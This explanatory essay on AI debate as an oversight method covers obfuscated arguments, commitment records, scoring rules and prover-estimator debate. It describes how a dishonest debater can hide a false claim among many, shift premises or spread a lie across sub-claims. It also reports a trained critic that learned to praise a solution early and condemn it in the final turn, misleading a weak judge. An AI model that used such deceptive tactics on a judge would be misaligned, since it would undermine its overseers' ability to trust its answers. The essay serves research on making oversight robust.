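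### Hiding one false claim among many

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false claim F. She chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can check, such as "the coin in this sealed box shows heads". She then claims that A is true and that A implies F.

If the coin shows heads, the second claim is false. If it shows tails, the first claim is false and the second counts as true, because in formal logic "if A, then F" is true whenever A is false. So exactly one of her claims is false, but nobody knows which.

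Alice can defend each claim with two more, using a new coin each time. To defend A, she uses a statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. She defends "A implies F" in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false (⇒ means "implies"):

| Coin A | Coin that matters next | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | C shows heads | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
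| Heads | C shows tails | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| Tails | B shows heads | B ⇒ A |
| Tails | B shows tails | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each further level doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After 20 levels, it is hidden among about a million.

A judge would reject an argument about icebergs that depended on coins, so in practice the dishonest debater looks for relevant sub-claims that an honest expert might make. Each should be likely to be true if the dishonest answer is right, and about 50% likely if that answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the dishonest debater could find such sub-claims for every physics question they had been studying.

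The honest arguments in those debates were long too. For the "Three Bergs" puzzle, the honest side had written more than 20 steps, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. Two other honest arguments had about 30 steps each and were less than half finished. In these, the debaters' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most about four percentage points, roughly 100% against 96%. Such a small gap matters in a long argument because 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely to be true have only a 29% chance of all being true. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

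Barnes had run into a similar problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that water squirts further from one pipe. Barnes was fairly sure this conclusion was wrong, because without friction it would make a perpetual motion machine possible, but couldn't find the faulty step in the argument.

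### The limit for real debaters

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class within PSPACE. MA stands for Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it using random choices. The whole proof must be short enough to write out and check in polynomial time. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* similarly notes that debate reaches a smaller class without the assumption of optimal play.

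A reader suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments, read each other's, and then quote short passages during the debate. Someone replied that this would work, and was close to how debates would probably run in practice, but could not handle problems beyond the complexity class MA. The 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is similar, and it too covers only work that a person could have checked in full, given enough time. They left open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy for longer arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) takes up that problem with different rules.

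Much of what experts know may lie beyond this limit. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would let a layperson check it to the same standard. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach will work and another will get messy. The physicist may well be right, but cross-examination can only establish that they mean the same thing each time they make that claim.

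## Keeping a public record of commitments

A commitment record is a public list of what each debater has asserted or conceded, updated after every move. Unlike cross-examination, it does not depend on the opponent asking about the right phrase. People can use one as easily as models can, and philosophers wrote detailed rules for such records decades before anyone proposed AI debate.

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) traces the modern rules to work Charles Hamblin published in 1970 and 1971. Dialogue theorists call the record of commitments a commitment store, and it contains what people have said, whether or not they believe it. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something others infer from what a person says and does in conversation, and attributes the second view to Hamblin. In Prakken's example, a defendant who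 maintains their innocence in court is committed to being innocent even though they know they are guilty. A judge in an AI debate could likewise use a record without finding out what the models believe.

### What goes on the record

Prakken lists some basic rules that appear throughout the literature. A speaker who claims a proposition, or concedes one that the other side put forward, adds it to their record. Giving reasons for a claim adds those reasons too. Retracting a proposition removes it, and asking the other side to justify a claim doesn't change the record.

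Here is how the record might develop if the estate agent from earlier were more honest:

| Move | Agent's record | Buyer's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent claims, "You won't need a car." | No car needed | Empty |
| 2. The buyer asks, "Why not?" | No car needed | Empty |
| 3. The agent gives reasons: "The station is ten minutes away on foot, and the trains run all night." | No car needed; ten minutes on foot; trains run all night | Empty |
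| 4. The buyer concedes, "Yes, the trains do run all night." | No car needed; ten minutes on foot; trains run all night | Trains run all night |
| 5. The agent retracts: "I've just checked the map. I take back the ten minutes." | No car needed; trains run all night | Trains run all night |

After the fifth move, the agent still claims that the buyer won't need a car, but its only remaining reason is the trains. If the buyer asks why again, the agent has to find a better reason or give up the claim.

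Theorists disagree about how much a speaker commits to by giving a reason. In the system that Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995, the agent would also be committed to the step from the reasons to the conclusion, namely that if the station is ten minutes away on foot and the trains run all night, the buyer won't need a car. Recording this step helps against premise shifting because an argument that relies on two meanings of a phrase always fails either at a premise or at that step. With both on the record, a debater can't defend one and quietly drop the other.

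Mackenzie's 1979 system departs from the basic rules by putting a claim on the listener's record as well as the speaker's. The claim stays on the listener's record unless the listener challenges it. In a debate with tight word limits, that rule would favour a side that made more claims than its opponent had room to challenge.

Systems also differ in how they deal with contradictions. In Prakken's 2000 system, every move has to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. Mackenzie's system lets speakers hold contradictory commitments until their opponent demands that they withdraw one. Mackenzie's version seems better suited to AI debate, because the opponent has the knowledge and the incentive to find a contradiction. The judge then has to compare only two entries instead of checking the whole list after every move.

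### Taking something back

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, explains why retraction needs its own rules. If nobody could retract anything, neither side could ever persuade the other, and people who had contradicted themselves couldn't correct the mistake. But if people could retract whatever they liked, they could concede a premise, wait for the other side to build an argument on it, and then take it back. Hamblin's rules allowed both sides to do this forever. An accurate record doesn't solve the problem, because the two sides may agree about who said what even though one of them was relying on the retracted premise.

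Walton and Krabbe's solution depends on the type of commitment. Speakers have to defend an assertion if someone challenges it. They can withdraw it without explaining why, but they then also lose any reasons they gave for it and any premises that worked only in combination with it. Under this rule, the agent who withdrew the claim about the ten minutes would also lose the claim about the trains, since all-night trains don't help someone who can't easily get to the station. The claim about the car would remain, and the agent could offer a new argument for it.

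Someone who merely concedes a claim has no duty to defend it. The buyer agreed that the trains run all night, so the agent can use this in an argument but can't demand that the buyer prove it. People can withdraw some concessions freely and others only if they give a reason. A few are fixed for the whole discussion, for example because both sides accepted them as its starting point.

In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter argues that the fine skating weather will hold, citing the almanac's forecast. Olga accepts that the forecast is in the almanac but asks why anyone should trust it. Peter defends the almanac, and Olga replies, "Perhaps it isn't in the almanac." Krabbe thinks a relaxed discussion might allow her to withdraw what she had accepted, but a strict one shouldn't.

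Walton and Krabbe therefore put strict discussions inside relaxed ones. If one side refuses to accept something that seems to follow from its position, the other can demand a strict discussion of that point alone, with no retractions until it ends. If the challenger wins, the other side has to concede the point, and can retract it later only by also retracting one of the concessions the challenger used to win. A recursive AI debate also narrows to a single point, but the side that loses the point loses the whole debate.

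A debater may also want to change part of a claim without abandoning it. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) has rules that allow this in scientific debates about whether a chemical causes cancer. Participants must retract an assertion before asserting its opposite, but they can add a condition to their argument. Suppose a toxicologist argues that a chemical causes cancer in people because it does so in rats. When challenged, the toxicologist might add the condition that the exposure is heavy. Participants can also revise the degree of support recorded for each entry, on a scale from "open" to "certain". The toxicologist could lower the claim from "confirmed" to "plausible" and keep it on the record.

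These rules give an honest debater several ways to make corrections openly, though they don't settle how much a correction should count against the debater. A dishonest debater could also use them, by adding a condition that answers the latest objection. But the judge would see that the condition was added only after the objection.

### Why consistency should favour the truth

Kovařík and Carey brought these ideas into AI debate in 2019. They argued that debaters need a language rich enough to express abstract claims, and rules for how each argument changes the debaters' commitments, which Prakken calls effect rules.

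Kovařík and Carey expected consistency to be easier for a debater who describes the world as it is. A liar has to make each new lie fit every earlier commitment. They also thought that high-level claims would often save time, because the debaters could argue about one of them without going through all the details.

To study commitments mathematically, Kovařík and Carey suggested representing the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected facts in which learning one changes the probability of others. Suppose a debater claims that a roof leaks and concedes that it rained heavily last night. These commitments make it very likely that the attic is wet, so the debater would have trouble explaining a dry attic. The network would show which commitments make others more or less likely, and by how much. Kovařík and Carey considered this approach good for theory but not necessarily for real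 debates, because such networks are hard to obtain and require a lot of computation.

They proposed this as future work and proved nothing about it. The argument is most convincing when a debate is long enough for a liar to accumulate many connected commitments. In a debate of three short turns, a liar may need to invent very little. Honest debaters also make mistakes, and one who gets a detail wrong early can contradict it later by telling the truth.

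### Language models that keep the record

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a system called PERSUASIO that uses Prakken's rules for debates between language models, between people, or between a person and a model. Each turn works like this:

1. A debater writes up to five sentences.
2. A model labels each sentence as a claim, a reason, a request for reasons, a neutral question, a concession or a retraction. It sees the two previous turns, because a reason can look just like a claim out of context.
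3. Separate model calls update the speaker's record. One checks whether the record already contains something similar to a new claim or reason, and the system adds it if not. If the speaker has retracted something, another call identifies which entries to remove.
4. Further calls check whether the speaker has withdrawn their own opening claim or conceded the opponent's. Either ends the debate, and the speaker loses.

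If neither side gives up within 40 turns, the debate is a draw. Debates involving people also end in a draw after 30 minutes.

The update rules check whether a new claim repeats an earlier commitment, but not whether it contradicts one. Robinson and colleagues left consistency largely to the debating models, which received both sides' records before each turn and were instructed to write something consistent with their own.

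The researchers ran 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the UK, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Each model had a basic version, one that divided the work among several specialised agents, and one that could also look up examples of political arguments. The researchers then asked 3,234 people to compare pairs of excerpts and say which debater was more persuasive.

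Those readers ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. But in the ranking based on wins and losses, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The system that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o, came 13th, and the student whom readers ranked last came tenth.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models were more fluent than logical. The win record is weak evidence for this, because a debater that never gave up could do no worse than draw. Each model also decided whether it had conceded, and the researchers acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others. Their instructions ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. They ran no significance tests, and because a debate about welfare policy has no agreed correct answer, it can't show whether the rules favoured the truth.

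Prakken calls this kind of dialogue pure persuasion, because the participants' own commitments settle the outcome. AI debate is closer to a criminal trial, in which the court can convict a defendant who never confesses. The record would be evidence for the judge, who could still rule against a debater who refuses to concede.

PERSUASIO also shows that keeping an accurate record is difficult. Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling step on 60 sentences, and the models labelled roughly two-thirds of them correctly. The models' average scores across the six labels were between 0.60 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed examples and false alarms.

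In most of their errors, the models confused requests for reasons with neutral questions, which does not directly damage the record because neither adds anything to it. Leaving requests for reasons out of the test raised GPT-4o's score to between 0.76 and 0.78. Some of the remaining errors matter, since mistaking an ordinary claim for a retraction could remove a commitment or even end the debate. The test covered only the labels, so the later calls that update the record may add more errors. Newer models would probably do better than these three, which date from 2024 and 2025.

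### Breaking arguments into separate claims

Some of these errors arise because a model has to infer a debater's commitments from free text. Debaters can make this easier by stating each commitment separately. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) tested such a format, called the Grounded Debate Protocol, in cooperative discussions of medical questions.

One concern is that models may agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. In one example, three models all recommend atropine for a patient whose slow heartbeat is causing symptoms, but each explains the drug's action differently, and the explanations can't all be right. A majority vote would count this as unanimous agreement.

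Under the protocol, each model states its reasoning as separate, falsifiable claims and supports each with a named medical fact. In the next round, it agrees with, disagrees with or extends a particular claim made by another model. To disagree, it must name a fact that counts against the claim. A model may change its answer only if another model offers a more compelling fact or if it finds a factual error in its own reasoning, not merely to match the majority.

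When models chose the same answer, Wang and Yang scored how similar their reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 1. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the average was 0.892 after an ordinary discussion and 0.952 with the protocol, a very large difference of 1.43 standard deviations. The difference was 1.62 standard deviations on a second set of questions and 1.99 when they repeated that test with another model on 100 of the questions. Removing the protocol's labels, which might have inflated the similarity scores, reduced the effect by only 6% to 10%.

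With the protocol, the models gave more similar reasons but weren't right more often. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower in both of the larger tests and 6 points lower in the smaller one, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

The protocol may also have exposed more contradictions. After the second round, the scoring program found contradictions in 9.8% of the matched reasoning steps on the exam questions, compared with 3.5% in ordinary discussions. Wang and Yang suggest that vague text had been hiding them. But they had to leave out questions on which no two models agreed, which made up 15.2% of the questions after ordinary discussion. If every step on those questions had been contradictory, the figure for ordinary discussion would have been 18.2%.

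They also examined the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning in each condition. Models relied on conflicting facts in 12 of these answers with the protocol and in two without it. This comparison is only suggestive, because the protocol had eliminated several other kinds of mismatch, leaving more of the 50 places for this one.

All these scores compare different models with one another. They don't measure whether a single debater keeps its premises the same between rounds, and none of the models was trying to mislead anyone. For AI debate, the useful part is the format, because a single claim with an explicit response is much easier to record than a paragraph.

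### No new arguments at the end

A debater can follow every rule about commitments and still gain an advantage by making its best argument last. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model trained to criticise answers learned to save its most valuable criticism for the final turn. The paper suggests borrowing a rule from American policy debate, a competitive format for school and university teams. Each speaker gives a long opening speech to set out arguments and a shorter rebuttal later. Speakers may not introduce new arguments in rebuttals, and judges ignore any that appear.

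This amounts to closing the record after the opening speeches. A strict version would be unfair to a debater who faces an unforeseeable objection. A commenter who works on AI debate therefore proposed that each side set out its full case in its first speech and add later arguments only in direct response to new developments. A critic who had an earlier chance to object to a step couldn't wait until the last speech to do so. For recursive debates, the commenter suggested letting either side give up a little of its reward in exchange for another round, so that it could answer a late surprise.

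Other former debaters were less enthusiastic about using competitive formats as a model. David Africa, who has won and judged major tournaments, replied that these formats are better evidence of how debate fails than of what it can achieve. Competitors speak extremely fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and Africa has seen something similar in experiments with AI debate. The commenter who proposed the exception agreed, and added that in the most competitive formats debaters often don't discuss the announced topic. The original post acknowledges that policy debaters read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible.

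The same commenter's more basic objection was that complete opening cases would limit what debate can verify to the class MA, because each side would have to write out its whole argument at the start.

The rule also does little to prevent premise shifting, because a debater can change what an old argument means without adding a new one. The exception would allow the iceberg debater to explain that "displacement" referred only to the ice, because that responds directly to the honest debater's challenge. Removing the exception would also prevent an honest debater from clarifying an ambiguous phrase.

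### When the words stay the same

Suppose the iceberg debater's record contains two entries, "the iceberg's displacement increases" and "if the iceberg's displacement increases, the tub overflows". Whichever entry the honest debater attacks, the iceberg debater can reply without contradicting the record, because only one meaning of "displacement" comes up in any one debate.

Alice's prime counts also pass this test, because she always makes the two halves add up to 26. A record contains only what a debater said on one branch, while saved copies of the debater can also show what it would have said on others.

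Copies also miss retractions made after they were saved. If a debater withdraws a claim in the fourth round and the opponent quotes an answer from a copy saved in the second, an honest revision can look like a contradiction. A record that keeps retractions visible prevents this, and under Walton and Krabbe's rules it also shows which other premises were withdrawn along with the claim. When a debater plainly contradicts something it said three rounds earlier, the record lists both statements, so nobody has to think of the right question to find the contradiction.

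Cross-examination and commitment tracking work better together. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) gives medical experts separate moves for asking why something is true and for asking what a term in it means. In an AI debate, a saved copy could answer the question about meaning, with its answer recorded as a commitment. If the copy says that "the iceberg" includes the air, the entry becomes "the displacement of the ice and air together increases". A later reply that more ice is underwater then supports a different claim from the one on the record, and the judge can see the difference.

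Whoever keeps the record has to preserve that difference. Before adding a claim, PERSUASIO uses a model to check whether the record already contains a similar one, and discards the new claim if it does. "The displacement of the ice increases" and "the displacement of the ice and air together increases" share most of their words. If the model treated them as the same claim, PERSUASIO would discard the evidence of the shift.

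## Scoring debaters for consistent probabilities

Debate rules need to set a penalty for contradictions exposed by a saved copy or a commitment record. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2019, a debater whom the judge caught misleading them lost the whole debate. Alternatively, debaters can state probabilities and receive penalties in proportion to their errors. A debater then receives a small penalty for moving from 80% to 75% and a large one for moving from 80% to 5%.

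### Scoring uncertain answers

Barnes and Christiano added probabilities to OpenAI's rules in 2020 because even an honest expert is often unsure. Declaring the better answer the winner would have rewarded exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. The higher number looks better whenever the claim is true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

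Their remedy was a proper scoring rule, which gives debaters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. It compares, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. Over 100 claims like this one, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on each of the 98 that are true, or 2 points in all. The honest debater gains 5.3 points on each of the two that are false, or 10.6 in all. Training then has to maximise the expected score instead of the number of wins.

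Claims that depend on each other cause another problem. Suppose Alice argues that A and B are both true, so Bob's answer must be wrong. Bob has other good reasons to trust his answer, so he knows that A and B can't both be true, but he can't tell which is false. He faced this problem with Alice's two claims about the factors of RSA-2048.

If Bob gives claims A and B 50% each, a judge who treats them as independent will multiply the two and conclude that Alice has a 25% chance of being right, though Bob thinks she has none. Barnes and Christiano therefore had both debaters answer each of Alice's questions on the assumption that her answers to her earlier questions were correct. Bob then says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true, which multiply to the 0% he believes. The rule also makes Alice defend B on the assumption that A is true, so she can't defend each claim by giving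 up the other.

The small penalty for choosing a branch also keeps a debate from repeating itself endlessly. If the system picked a debater at random to choose each branch, a dishonest debater could ask the same question on every turn, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand. Instead, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they would accept the penalty to continue. If neither would, the debate ends. If only one would, that debater chooses the branch. If both would, the system picks one of them at random to choose it.

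### A prover and an estimator

These rules still required the honest debater to find the faulty step, which is impossible in an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, first released in 2025 and revised in July 2026, gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, makes the argument, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of it is to be true.

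1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. Together, these imply a new probability for the claim Alice has just split.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, Bob pays her in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
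5. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the old probability in that round.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

In earlier forms of recursive debate, Bob had to pick the branch with the mistake. Here Alice picks the branch and has to find a mistake in Bob's numbers. If neither of them can find one, Bob wins.

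The payment to Alice in each round is:

weight of the round × direction × (new probability − old probability)

The direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The weight grows by a fixed factor, ρ, each round and reaches 1 in the last round. The actual protocol draws a random true-or-false outcome from Bob's probabilities instead of using the new probability directly, but the average score is the same.

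Alice also receives a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when Bob assigns her answer a high probability. This gives Bob a reason to understate that probability.

### What a convenient change costs

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a flat is quiet at night. Both debaters take this to mean that a sound meter stayed below a certain level on at least two of three nights. The meter stayed below that level on all three. Alice splits her claim into one sub-claim for each night. The debate has two rounds and ρ is 2, so the initial score has a weight of 0.25, the first round's score 0.5 and the last round's score 1.

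Bob knows the flat is quiet but says there is only a 20% chance that it is. This cuts Alice's average initial payment from 0.25 to 0.05. She says 20% is too low and asks for his estimates for the three nights. The table gives her average payments for four ways Bob might play.

| Bob's estimates | Initial payment | First round | Last round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the claim, 100% for each night | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
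| 20% for the claim, then 100% for each night | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the claim, then 80% for each night | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20% for the claim, then 47% for each night | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the second row, Bob switches to the truth when Alice asks about individual nights. His new estimates imply that the flat is certainly quiet, so the probability has risen by 80 percentage points and his penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Lying at the start had lowered his penalty by 0.20, so he ends up 0.20 worse off than if he had been honest throughout.

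In the last row, Bob avoids any inconsistency. He says there is an 80% chance that exactly two nights were noisy, with each pair equally likely, and otherwise none were. This keeps the claim at 20%, but forces him to give each night only a 47% chance of being quiet. Alice picks a night, the judge sees that it was quiet, and Bob is penalized 0.53. In the third row, he compromises by saying there is a 30% chance that exactly two nights were noisy, and he is penalized in both rounds.

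Because the weights grow, Bob's later penalty is larger than the one he avoided by lying, whether he corrects himself or leaves it to the judge.

Bob can still change his mind. If he honestly doesn't know about the flat, looking at the details will sometimes raise his estimate and sometimes lower it. Alice gains only if she can predict the direction, so Bob loses nothing on average from changes she can't predict.

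### When Alice is wrong

With RSA-2048, Bob can now win without finding a factor. He gives Alice's claim that there are no factors a probability of 0%, and says the factor is equally likely to be in either of her two ranges. Each time she picks a range and splits it, he divides its probability equally between the two parts. Alice can't tell whether any of these probabilities is too high or too low. If the judge finds no factor in the last range after 20 splits, Bob's error is only about one in a million.

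*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves a general version of this result. With d + 1 rounds, an honest Alice with a suitable argument receives at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, which is 0.25 in the example of the flat. If Alice answers only 60% of questions correctly, Bob can hold her to 60% of that, or 0.15, plus an error that he can reduce by doing more computation. The computation grows with the number of sub-claims in each round, by a factor of 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

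The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. A dishonest Alice may still come out ahead in a particular debate, and the judge's payments don't reliably show who was right on a given question. An average guarantee may be enough for training, which adjusts a model over many debates, but it is a weak basis for trusting any single answer.

Training follows a fixed order too. Alice chooses a strategy first, and Bob then finds his best response. In practice, Bob is updated several times for each update to Alice. The proof has to cover only the result of this ordered game, whereas in cross-examination the two debaters might keep changing strategies in response to each other forever. If Alice can nearly always give a suitable argument, the game rewards her for answering nearly every question correctly.

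The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it doesn't show how to train him. It builds his estimates by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Irving said that the result wouldn't hold if Alice were a much stronger model.

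Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if the judge had a systematic bias, such as finding claims with a positive tone more believable. Bob could try to predict the judge's verdicts instead of the truth, but those verdicts might contradict each other. Alice chooses the sub-claims, so she could make Bob either disagree with the judge or contradict himself, and the scoring would penalize him either way. Irving called this "a big issue".

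### Arguments that depend on every step

The guarantee for an honest Alice holds only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each of Bob's sub-claim estimates is off by at most ε, the probability they imply for the main claim is off by at most ρ × ε.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and Alice claims only that most do. Making her claim false would require reversing the findings of a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If Bob's estimate for each study is off by at most 5 percentage points, his implied estimate for Alice's claim is off by at most 20.

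Now suppose Alice correctly claims that all ten fire doors in a building work. With the same weights as for the flat, Bob again starts by giving the claim a 20% chance. He then says there is an 80% chance that exactly one door is broken, and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. This still gives the claim 20%, so he gets no penalty for inconsistency. But it also gives each door a 92% chance of working, so when the judge checks one and finds that it works, he loses only 0.08. Alice receives 0.13 in total, compared with 0.25 if Bob had been honest. Bob gains by lying about the building because he can spread the lie over ten doors.

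Raising ρ to 10 would fix this example. Bob's lie would then save him only 0.008 at the start and still cost him 0.08 at the end. But an honest Alice would earn just 0.01, and learning anything from such small payments would take many more debates. The number needed grows roughly as ρ^d, so when d is 10, it is about a thousand for ρ = 2 and about a million for ρ = 4. When ρ is as large as the number of sub-claims, the protocol needs no fewer debates than checking branches at random.

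An honest Alice whose only argument is unstable can therefore lose even though both debaters know she is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defends this as the safer error, since the protocol can't distinguish her argument from a false one that is also unstable.

Barnes was impressed by the proof but didn't think it solved the original examples from OpenAI's human debates. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes pointed out that requiring stability excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The original problem was to accept honest arguments of this kind while rejecting dishonest ones, and the protocol excludes both. Barnes also thought the honest debaters in those experiments might have been able to build more stable arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

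These comments concerned the 2025 version, which used a stricter definition of stability and had an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and corrected it for the 2026 revision. The new definition allows a higher ρ for fragile arguments, but checking these arguments still takes a lot of work.

Independent evidence is the main way to make an argument stable. If enough independent pieces of evidence support a claim, Alice can rely on the majority, and a mistake about one of them matters little. But someone has to know that the pieces are independent. Three quiet nights, for example, are much less convincing if the neighbours were away all week. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge could tell that evidence is independent, and how often real questions have enough of it.

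### When the words change meaning

The theorem assumes that every sub-claim has one correct answer, fixed in advance. An ambiguous phrase breaks that assumption, and Alice could use one to make an honest Bob look inconsistent.

Suppose Alice claims that the iceberg's displacement increases and that this makes the tub overflow. Bob takes "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, so he gives the first claim 100% and the second 0%. Alice picks the first claim, says that 100% is too high, and splits it into sub-claims about the ice and air together. If Bob answers these honestly, the implied probability of the first claim falls to 0%, and he loses the full amount for the round. If he had included the air from the start and said 0%, she could have called that too low and asked only about the ice. If he had said 50%, he would lose half that amount under either meaning.

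In each of these cases, Alice has changed what Bob's number refers to, while his view of the iceberg has stayed the same. She can do this because she sees the number before she chooses the sub-claims. In the formal version, a fixed procedure combines the sub-claims, which rules this out. In the plain-language version that Brown-Cohen and Irving describe, the judge decides whether Bob's estimates are consistent, so the judge would have to notice the change in meaning.

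Barnes and Christiano were wary of asking whether a claim was true, because some claims are hard to call either true or false. Their example was "The King of France is bald", when France has no king. They instead had debaters argue about which of two answers was better, and used cross-examination to settle what phrases meant. Prover-estimator debate could also use cross-examination, by asking a saved copy of Alice what she means before Bob gives his estimate.

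It already does something similar in the last round, when Alice must supply the evidence for the final claim without seeing the rest of the debate. She can't adapt the evidence to the branch, so all her possible answers at that level belong to one fixed body of evidence. But the meaning of a phrase from an earlier round can still change.

### A first attempt at training

Few researchers have tested these ideas on language models. The training runs in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift* (2026) used unequal roles, partly because of prover-estimator debate, but did not use its probability scoring. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both a prover and an estimator, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The questions were about passages often several thousand words long, and stronger models judged in place of a human.

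The training didn't work. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in its probabilities varied widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models did little better, although training the largest for 120 rounds took four days.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn from reinforcement learning. They argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain it, but their evidence for that is thin. They also say the agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. They acknowledge that their debates were short and that they didn't test obfuscated arguments, and they don't regard the results as refuting the theory.

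The experiment also left out the penalty for inconsistency between rounds. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the stronger models' verdict on each sub-claim, using the squared error of its probabilities. An estimator could therefore change its view from one round to the next without any direct penalty.

One of their observations would also matter for the full protocol. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first sub-claim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. Comparing these estimates between rounds would have revealed little about the estimator's consistency, because the prover had changed the subject.

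## How language models behave as debaters and under questioning

Without special training, language models often agree too readily to make good opponents. Carro and colleagues feared that their two debaters would end up arguing the same position in different words, because developers train such models to be truthful. Partly for that reason, they told each debater to keep to a single line of argument. In two sets of experiments from the summer of 2026, critics trained to win learned to attack nearly every solution they saw.

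### A critic that praised, then condemned

In July 2026, a team of researchers published training runs in which Qwen3-30B played both debaters and a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, acted as the judge. The questions were competition mathematics problems from the harder levels of a standard set. When the researchers let both debaters offer an answer, the two often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or quibbled over details. So the team had one debater propose a solution and the other criticise it. The longer version had four turns:

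1. The proposer gives a solution.
2. The critic responds.
3. The proposer replies.
4. The critic makes a final statement, and the judge decides whether to accept the solution.

The critic learned to write in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer little to answer. In its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, the critic said the same proposal was incorrect, using strong, emotional language. The researchers call this a "back-stab" strategy.

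The Llama judge was misled, and after about 50 training steps its verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. When the researchers used Qwen3-30B as the judge too, the same decline was slower and smaller.

The proposals nevertheless kept getting more accurate. Training compared each proposal's reward with the rewards for other attempts at the same question, so the proposer could still learn from a judge that was far too harsh. For example, if the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one.

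With the Llama judge, debate training raised accuracy more than training a proposer without a critic, but less than training one on the known answers. The researchers were cautious about this comparison because they showed results from a single random seed and had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. The findings about the critic's behaviour are easier to trust, because the researchers could read it in the transcripts and saw similar patterns with both judges.

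Both statements were in a short transcript, so finding the contradiction didn't require a saved copy or a commitment record. The judge read both and believed the later one.

Llama 3.1 8B may be unusually easy to sway. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models multiple-choice questions and, whenever a model answered correctly, showed it an argument for a wrong option. This Llama model dropped its correct answer 97.3% of the time, and a one-sentence argument worked as well as a ten-sentence one. Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest model, dropped its correct answer 17.5% of the time. A judge hears both sides, so these rates don't apply directly to judging, but a model that gives in to one sentence is poorly suited to weigh a critic's final outburst against its earlier praise.

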